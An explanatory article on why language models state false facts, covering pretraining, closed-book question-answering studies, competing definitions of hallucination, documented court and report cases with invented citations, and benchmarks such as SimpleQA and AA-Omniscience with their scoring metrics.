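# False statements of fact by language models, and tracing them to sources

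## Language models as sources of facts

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to look things up. Much of what the models state is true, but some of it is false. The false statements are as fluent as the true ones, so the wording of an answer gives a reader little help in telling them apart. A model makes a factual error when it states something false about the world. Most people call this a hallucination, though that word has other meanings too.

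### How a text predictor comes to state facts

The unit of prediction is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the example of a text that breaks off at "process of knowledge". The model continues with "acquisition", then a comma, then "justification", each time taking in everything written so far. In symbols, the model assigns a sequence of tokens the probability

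$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The model computes these factors from its parameters (also called weights), adjustable numbers of which GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion.

Developers set a model's parameters mainly during pretraining, the first stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training process adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. The penalty is about 1.6 if p was 0.2 and about 0.1 if p was 0.9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale of pretraining at billions or trillions of examples and weeks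 or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then adjust the model further in post-training, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

Language models learn facts in pretraining because facts help them predict text, though nothing in the procedure refers to truth. Suppose the training text contains "Dante was born in Florence" many times. After "Dante was born in", a model that has learned only grammar can narrow the next word to a place or a date, but must spread its probability over thousands of candidates. A model whose parameters link Dante to Florence can put most of its probability on one word, so its penalty is smaller. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state in this way from its parameters, without looking anything up. For the same reason, training also pushes a model to learn a falsehood that many web pages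 repeat.

### Triples, knowledge bases and retrieval

Before language models, computers stored facts in more orderly ways. A triple states one fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland), and a knowledge base is a structured store of such facts. Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, is a large public example. A program can send it the query (Dante, born in, X) and get back the stored value of X.

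Filling the store with facts is called knowledge base population. For example, a program reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and adds the triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). The program has to find the names, work out whom "she" or "the physicist" refers to, match each name to the right entry, and recognise the relation the sentence expresses. Matching names can be hard. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) shows a Wikipedia article about an American football player in which "Buffalo" sometimes means the player's team and sometimes the city.

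Open-domain question answering means answering factual questions on any subject, such as "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?", without being given a passage that contains the answer. Until about 2020, most systems for this task relied on retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents for relevant ones. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) describes the common design as a retriever, which finds the documents, and a reader, which produces the answer from them. For the Roosevelt question, the retriever might return the Wikipedia article on Roosevelt, and the reader would pick out "January 1882".

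### Two results that made models look like stores of facts

In 2019 it was unclear how many facts a pretrained model held. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called LAMA, which turns triples into sentences with a gap, so that (Dante, born in, Florence) becomes "Dante was born in ____", and checks which of about 21,000 candidate words a model ranks highest. The approach was appealing partly because a model that could fill in the gap would skip the steps of populating a knowledge base, where errors accumulate.

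The best of the six models tested was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. On some 34,000 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, its top prediction was right 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to express them, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT-large scored 74.5% on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as "capital of", and 1.4% on a separate set of birth dates.

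Always giving the most common object for each relation would have scored up to 22.0%. BERT-large's overall score was only about ten points higher, and its lead shrank to about two points on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. Petroni and colleagues also cautioned that the model might have learned which names tend to occur together without having "understood" any sentence that states the fact. Its mistakes are consistent with this, since they were generally of the right type. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, and for the developer of the software kit JDK, it ranked IBM first when the answer was Oracle. Both errors would look plausible to a reader who did not already know the answers.

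Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used real questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They compared a system that can search documents to a student in an open-book exam, and a model that has only its parameters to a student in a closed-book one. Researchers still use these terms. Closed-book answering draws on parametric knowledge alone, while open-book answering uses documents that someone supplies or the system retrieves. The team further trained T5, a Google model in four sizes, on questions paired with answers, and gave it no documents.

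Scores rose with model size. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz leagues, the version with 220 million parameters got 29.1% and the version with 11 billion got 50.1%. Extra pretraining on sentences with the names and dates blanked out raised the best model's score to 61.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, that model scored 35.2%, against 41.5% for the best open-book system in the comparison. The automatic scoring was too harsh. When the researchers read 150 answers it had marked wrong, they judged only 62% of them to be really wrong. One of the others gave an actor's full name where the answer key had "Kate Mulgrew".

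A model with no access to any document could answer questions nearly as well as systems built around search. But Roberts and colleagues wrote that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Open-book systems usually give some indication of the text they used, but theirs gave none. The training objective also does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and it provides no way to correct one afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) combined the two approaches, using a pretrained model that consults retrieved documents before writing its answer. Replacing the document collection updates what the system can answer without new training.

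### What later work found about parametric knowledge

Research since 2025 has made it much clearer where language models get their facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models pretrained on ordinary text with models pretrained on anonymised text. At 3 billion parameters, closed-book accuracy on LAMA was 40.3% with ordinary text and 3.8% with anonymised text. How often a fact appears in the training text also matters a great deal. Gottesman and colleagues pretrained small models on Wikipedia, with every mention of a person, place or thing labelled. Their best model answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together in the text.

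Today's large models hold far more facts, but the same pattern appears. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested GPT 5.4 and models of the Gemini 3 family on share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the facts people have written about most, and for every year they failed to recall some of the lottery numbers. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested models whose pretraining text is public and found that accuracy rose sharply at every model size when the question came with a passage containing the answer, although the relative gain was smaller for larger models.

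The comparison with a knowledge base has held up less well. A knowledge base has one entry for the capital of France, and every query about it reads that entry. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether models work like this by following 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They asked for each fact in six formats, including an open question, a sentence with a gap and a multiple-choice question. If all formats drew on one shared entry, a model that could give a fact in one format and was competent at a second should also give the fact in the second. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases, the model did not do so by the expected point in training, though some of those facts may have appeared later. They also found, in finished models, small sets of components that supported one fact in one format. Switching these off in one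 model cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, and accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%.

Davidson and colleagues found a related difference between stating a fact and recognising it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on a changed version of the fact, the models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked whether the old answer was correct, they often accepted it as well as the new one. Asking a model to confirm its own statement is therefore a weak check, at least for facts that have changed.

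### Three faults that share the name "hallucination"

The earliest reports of false output concerned systems that had a text or a table to work from. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), usually cited under co-author Katherine Lee's name, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues described translations "completely untethered from the source material". They found such translations with a simple search and judged them deeply damaging to users' trust. They altered the source sentence, translated both versions, and counted a hallucination if the two translations differed drastically, as *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) explains.

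A year later Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, reported the same problem in programs that write a one-sentence biography from the table of facts on a Wikipedia page. The table for Frank Lino held a date of birth, a place of birth and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". An existing system wrote that Lino was "an American criminal defense attorney". Wikipedia's own sentence describes him as a member of the Bonanno crime family who became an informant. Human raters examined 500 sentences from each of four existing systems and found that between 66% and 80% contained no unsupported information. The training data may be part of the cause, because 62% of the human-written biographies diverge from their tables. Lino's table, for instance, doesn't mention the crime family, and a program trained on such pairs learns to add details.

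These studies judged output against a source given to the system. When people began asking models questions without providing a source, they judged the answers against facts about the world but kept the word "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two standards conflict. A user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies open-domain question answering might not, because it is true.

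A factual error, a departure from a supplied document and an unsupported statement are different faults. Suppose a model writes, "The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1931," about an invented bridge. If the bridge opened in 1934, the sentence is a factual error, whatever information the model had. If a user supplied a leaflet that gives 1934 and asked for a summary, the sentence departs from the document, even if the leaflet contains a misprint and 1931 is right. If no available leaflet, archive or web page gives any date, the sentence is an unsupported statement, which may well be true but which the evidence consulted neither confirms nor refutes. A document supports the sentence only if its content shows that the bridge opened in 1931.

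Researchers disagree about which of these faults count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues mark each claim in an answer as true, false or unknown against a stated reference, which may be a document, a database or the world, and count a hallucination only when at least one claim is false. The unsupported date is not a hallucination by that rule. It would be one in research on summaries, where any detail missing from the source counts, even if it is true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, consider only whether an answer is consistent with the user's input and the model's training data. In their example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. It names Tokyo in 2021, but the right answer is Paris in 2024. They class this as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination.

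Their distinction is useful to developers, who need to know whether a model has misreported its training text or the text is out of date. It is hard for anyone else to apply, because the makers of the leading models disclose little about their training data. The person who asked about the Olympics has a wrong answer either way. The choice of definition also affects what a test measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things.

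### The trust problem

Language models have made advances possible in open-domain question answering and knowledge base population, which both depend on facts, but they also produce false statements. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often cannot easily tell where a model picked up an assertion, or whether the assertion is correct. It proposes fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular factual statement, and presents the first quantitative test of methods for it.

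Checking whether a model's answer is true is separate from tracing its source. Someone with an almanac can check the answer without learning where the model got it. An answer can also be wrong even after its sources are found. If a model wrongly names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, the articles it learned from could all have been accurate when they were published.

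## Documented cases of false statements

### Early cases, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks and meant to summarise research and write encyclopedia-style articles. Users soon got it to write about the history of bears in space and to attribute nonexistent papers to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and reported that the answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days.

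Three months later Google advertised its chatbot Bard with a sample answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, written for a nine-year-old. The answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004. The claim resembled a true one, since NASA had announced in 2022 that astronomers had for the first time used Webb to take such a picture. Astronomers pointed out the mistake and Reuters reported it. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, though the launch event had also disappointed investors.

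In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury, and the airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim. The passenger's lawyers had little access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Their filing relied on at least six decisions that do not exist, complete with quotations and internal citations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and it answered that it was.

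Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the decisions. The passenger's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a false opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that appeals courts have since quoted his line "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" to other lawyers.

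In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied, but the airline refused because its rules excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with those rules.

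Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149). It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot may have been a simpler program than a language model, though people often cite the case as one about language models. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

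### Invented precedents in the English courts

The best-known English case began as a housing dispute between Frederick Ayinde and a London council. His lawyers, a junior barrister and a law centre, supported his claim with five precedents that do not exist. One was *R (Ibrahim) v Waltham Forest LBC* [2019] EWHC 1873 (Admin), a citation that includes a year, court and judgment number. The lawyers also described the court's supposed decision and reasoning. Green (2025), in *A close reading of the "AI" fake cases judgment*, examined the five names and citations and found nothing that would make an experienced lawyer doubt them. The dates were mostly recent, as they would be in a real filing of this kind.

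The council's lawyers could not find the cases cited on Ayinde's behalf. The New Law Journal (2025) reported that Ayinde's solicitors called the problem "minor citation errors" and "cosmetic errors". Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the legal team to pay costs and referred it to the regulators. He did not find that AI was to blame. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* argues that AI is the most plausible explanation and perhaps the most charitable one, since the alternative is that a lawyer made the cases up.

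In June 2025 the High Court again considered the conduct of Ayinde's lawyers, along with that of a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The solicitor admitted relying on his client's legal research, which included 18 fake cases, according to the New Law Journal. In the joint judgment, *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the judges wrote that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. They compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work, or for "information obtained from an internet search".

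The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, has since put nonexistent cases before the High Court at least twice. In the first instance, the CPS's grounds for opposing two Romanians' appeals against extradition cited two authorities that do not exist. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1603* dates that document to 3 June 2025. A junior barrister repeated both citations in a later submission. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeals proceed. The junior barrister queried them internally shortly before the other side did. The CPS's main written argument of February 2026 left them out without explaining that they were false.

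The CPS told the court that the citations had probably come from AI but that "the operative cause was human error", Legal Cheek (2026) reported. According to Legal Futures, managers reviewed 78 cases the same lawyer had handled and found no similar problem. The court learned of the errors before it heard the appeals, so they did not affect the result. According to the Law Gazette, Mr Justice Sweeting still described them in his judgment because they might have had serious consequences in other circumstances.

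The second case, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), concerned a boy of 14 whom the CPS had charged with an offence allegedly committed when he was 11. In July 2026 the High Court prohibited anyone from identifying him (*LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)*, 2026). His solicitors had asked the CPS to reconsider the charge, but on 21 April 2026 a Senior Crown Prosecutor decided to continue. Her written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a case that does not exist. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS did not disclose the record to the boy's lawyers until 7 October, and they then discovered the false citation, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), which draws on the judgment.

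The prosecutor then said that the citation was a mistake and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision of 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions she had drawn from the case were not in *R v JTB* either. On 29 October the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes their reasoning that the issue was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, whichever case the prosecutor had credited them to. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others, so they found no error in the law the prosecutor had attributed to the false source.

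The judges did not say how *R v J* got into the record, and they did not mention AI in their judgment. The Guardian reported on 3 November 2026 that the details were understood to come from an AI summary that appeared during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor may not have meant to use a language model.

### Real cases with false descriptions

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief that misdescribed real decisions in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions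 of the cases.

The defendants objected that the lawyer was treating the errors as typos. He complained that they should have raised the matter with him first and accused them of seeking an advantage in the lawsuit. Months later, Vice Chancellor Lori Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" once a lawyer has submitted fabricated quotations to a court.

The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool he used, Perplexity Enterprise, which searches for material and writes answers from it. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review anything an AI tool produced, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the citations himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not hold the firm jointly responsible, because it had these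 safeguards. His clients had meanwhile won the fee dispute.

A false description of a real case is harder to catch than a fake case. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones and flags any it cannot find. The tool would flag nonexistent cases like those in *Mata*, but not a false description of a real one. Hicks says that only a careful reading of the cited case will reveal such an error.

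Attempts to explain or correct errors in court filings have also gone wrong. Brinsa reports that the US Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility examined a federal prosecutor who had filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings. When the court demanded an explanation, the prosecutor blamed a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that an AI tool had produced the errors. The office found that he had knowingly breached his duty to be honest with the court. In another US case, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had to correct a brief that cited fake cases, and Techdirt reported in June 2026 that the corrected brief contained more of them.

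### Reports, news articles and private people

One of the most expensive known cases outside court is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government, which published it in July 2025. The government was paying about A$440,000 for the report, a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor at his university with a nonexistent book. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. In October, the Associated Press reported that he had found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a judge.

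Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model. The government department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. But Rudge told the Guardian that the new version often replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular piece of evidence. If he is right, the corrected references are real but still misleading, because Deloitte's team found them after writing the statements they appear to support.

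A model can also introduce a false reference when nobody has asked it for facts. In music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Anthropic's side used Claude to format the references in an expert's statement. The result cited an article that does not exist. The lawyers later identified the real article behind the false reference, according to MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem*. In May 2025 the judge called the episode a "serious concern".

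False statements can also harm the private people they describe. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he had been sentenced to 21 years for murdering them and trying to kill a third son. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate.

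By then ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb acknowledged that the chatbot no longer gave this answer about Holmen. But noyb objected that neither Holmen nor anyone else could tell whether the false story was still in the model's parameters. There is no public evidence that anyone acted on the story. Holmen worried that somebody might read it and believe it.

The named person can also be invented. In June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months, including "Sarah Chen" and "Javier Morales". The EFF could tell because it knows its own staff, but an ordinary reader would have had to look up each name.

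### What the false statements had in common

All of these statements were specific. *R v J* came with a year, a court and a number, and Holmen's supposed victims had ages and a date of death. Such detail is much weaker evidence that a statement is true when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. A person who can give the number of a judgment has usually looked at the judgment, but a model can follow the pattern of such numbers to produce one for a judgment that never existed.

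The statements also had the form that readers in each field expect. The invented precedents in *Ayinde* were cases between plausible claimants and local councils, the invented book in Deloitte's report was attributed to a real professor, and the *Mata* lawyers could produce whole judicial opinions on request. Early tests found similar errors, such as Rome instead of Florence as a composer's birthplace. Busy people tend to check the form of a statement. Before anyone questioned the CPS's false citations, at least two prosecutors and a barrister had handled them, and the Delaware brief went through a citation check.

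The false statements often appeared alongside true details. Moffatt could get a bereavement fare, but could not claim it after travelling, and Holmen lived in Trondheim with his sons. A reader who confirms the true details in such an answer has some reason to believe the rest, including the false statements.

Where the model's output is public, it contains no sign of doubt at the point of the error. ChatGPT confirmed that *Varghese* was real as readily as it had first cited the case. Chatbots usually display a notice that they can make mistakes, but the notice is the same whether the answer is true or false. In most of the court cases, only the finished filing is public, so the model's output may have included caveats that a lawyer deleted.

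People discovered these errors because they looked for the source or already knew the facts. The other side's lawyers usually found them in the court cases, and a researcher who knew the professor's work found them in the Deloitte case.

### Counts of court cases

Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court filings were a problem. It held 149 cases in early June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

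The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Robert reports that Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The figures for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390. That leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures count cases by decision date, Charlotin must have found most of the other 254 afterwards. The recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection could explain the earlier rise, because it should have turned up more old cases too. Some have turned up since, although many may date from late 2025.

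In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker. He knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by 28 October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). About a quarter come from employment tribunals and 17% from the High Court. He provisionally classifies 64% as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers or law firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Lee writes that he was wrong to expect the technology to improve enough by now for the problem to fade.

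A third count, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, covers only published judgments in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

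### The limits of case lists

None of these lists gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divided the US cases then in Charlotin's database, just over 955, by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023, and found one documented case in about 41,000. Vaquill reported that the database listed 1,492 US cases by October 2026, which would be about one in 27,000 using the same total. LexBlog notes that its calculation misses false citations nobody caught and includes cases in which nobody used AI.

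The second weakness is hard to fix. Stanford researchers, whose study Brinsa describes, estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints in one Californian county showing signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. But the results of AI detectors depend heavily on their settings. On one sample, a detector marked about 10% of the complaints as written by AI at one setting and about 98% at another. The researchers therefore used documented hallucination cases to calibrate their estimates, and they trust an estimate for many filings more than a judgment about one. Tests that ask a model a fixed set of questions, covered in later sections, avoid this difficulty because the number of questions is known.

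The lists also contain disproportionately many cases from places where somebody checks for mistakes. In a court case, the opposing side gains by finding a mistake in a filing, and the judge may describe it in a public ruling. A company's internal memo or a student's notes have no such readers. Coverage is uneven even among courts. About 68% of the cases in Charlotin's database in October 2026 were American, and he told Robert that US court information is easier to get. In Britain, many lower court decisions are never published, and Lee told the Guardian that the known cases might be the "tip of the iceberg".

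For the same reason, the lists are weak evidence of who makes the most errors. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, looked at 114 cases involving lawyers and attributed 64 of the faulty filings to the plaintiff's side and 35 to the defendant's. Plaintiffs' lawyers may use AI more, check its output less, or face opponents with more time to look for mistakes. Lee similarly warns that his own figures do not establish how often different groups make errors.

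The lists define a case differently, too. Charlotin normally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Lee includes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. One of the Bureau's 25 cases is a serious misuse of AI, but of a different kind from inventing a precedent. A police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement designed to make a judge "weep".

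Some listed cases may not involve AI. The LLM Production Incident Tracker, a database of AI failures, includes *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska Supreme Court case about fictitious citations. Newsroom America reports that the lawyer denied using generative AI to write the passage containing them, and that the court did not establish that AI was responsible. The denial may be untrue, since other lawyers have concealed their use of AI. But people also copied citations wrongly and misdescribed cases before chatbots existed, so a reader cannot tell from a false citation alone whether a person or an AI produced it.

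## Measuring how often models state false facts

Researchers can measure a model's error rate, which lists of court cases do not provide, by asking it a fixed list of questions and grading every reply. Most of these tests are closed-book, so the model has to answer from the knowledge stored in its parameters or reply that it does not know.

### How a closed-book test works

A question suits this kind of test if it has one short answer that a grader can check, such as a name, date or number. In 2024, Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 such questions whose design later tests followed. They accepted a question only if two people had independently reached the same answer, and looked for questions that GPT-4 sometimes got wrong.

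An automatic grader marked each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy alone does not show how often a model is wrong, because models can decline to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was also wrong more often, on 61% of the questions compared with 36%. GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and Claude declined 35%.

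Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) built a harder test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the weak ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the documentation for the programming language Python was last modified, because the answer is a detail of one web page.

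The model under test gets no tools. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to make clear if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares the reply with the answer key and gives it one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the key is 24.8. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a table, the reply counts as not attempted.

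### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted replies. Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from them:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. It doesn't penalise wrong guesses, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate excludes correct replies and is the share of the rest that are wrong, as opposed to partial or unattempted.

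Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest before answering. The difference between the two figures means that about 12% of its replies are wrong. It failed to get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 57% (12/21). Both published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

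By comparison, a hypothetical Model B has an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 4%. It fails to get half the questions right and hallucinates on 4% of that half, which is 2% of all questions.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 50% |
| Incorrect | about 12% | 2% |
| Partial or not attempted | about 9% | 48% |
| Net score | 67 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 4% |

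Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, which measures how far right answers outnumber wrong ones over the whole test. Model B has the lower hallucination rate, which measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. Neither measures how likely a given answer is to be wrong, which is what a reader with an answer on the screen wants to know. Of the answers graded either correct or incorrect, about 13% of Fable 5.2's are wrong (12 out of 91) and about 4% of Model B's (2 out of 52).

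The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer. If each wrong answer subtracted *w* points instead, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12*w* and Model B 50 − 2*w*, so Model B would be ahead once *w* passed 2.9. Someone preparing a pub quiz would probably do better with Fable 5.2, but a lawyer who could be fined for one invented precedent might prefer Model B, even though it declines or only partly answers nearly half the questions.

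Both measures can also mislead. A model that declined every question would have scored a net 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests. No real model came close to this, and the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model that answers everything and gets half right would score 25 instead of 0.

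The hallucination rate can rise without any new false statements. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20%, because it answered 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 10 wrong, but the rate is now 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in the company's overall ranking of models.

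### Results since November 2025

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 was wrong on about half of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, got 16% right but had a higher net score than GPT-5 because it often declined to answer.

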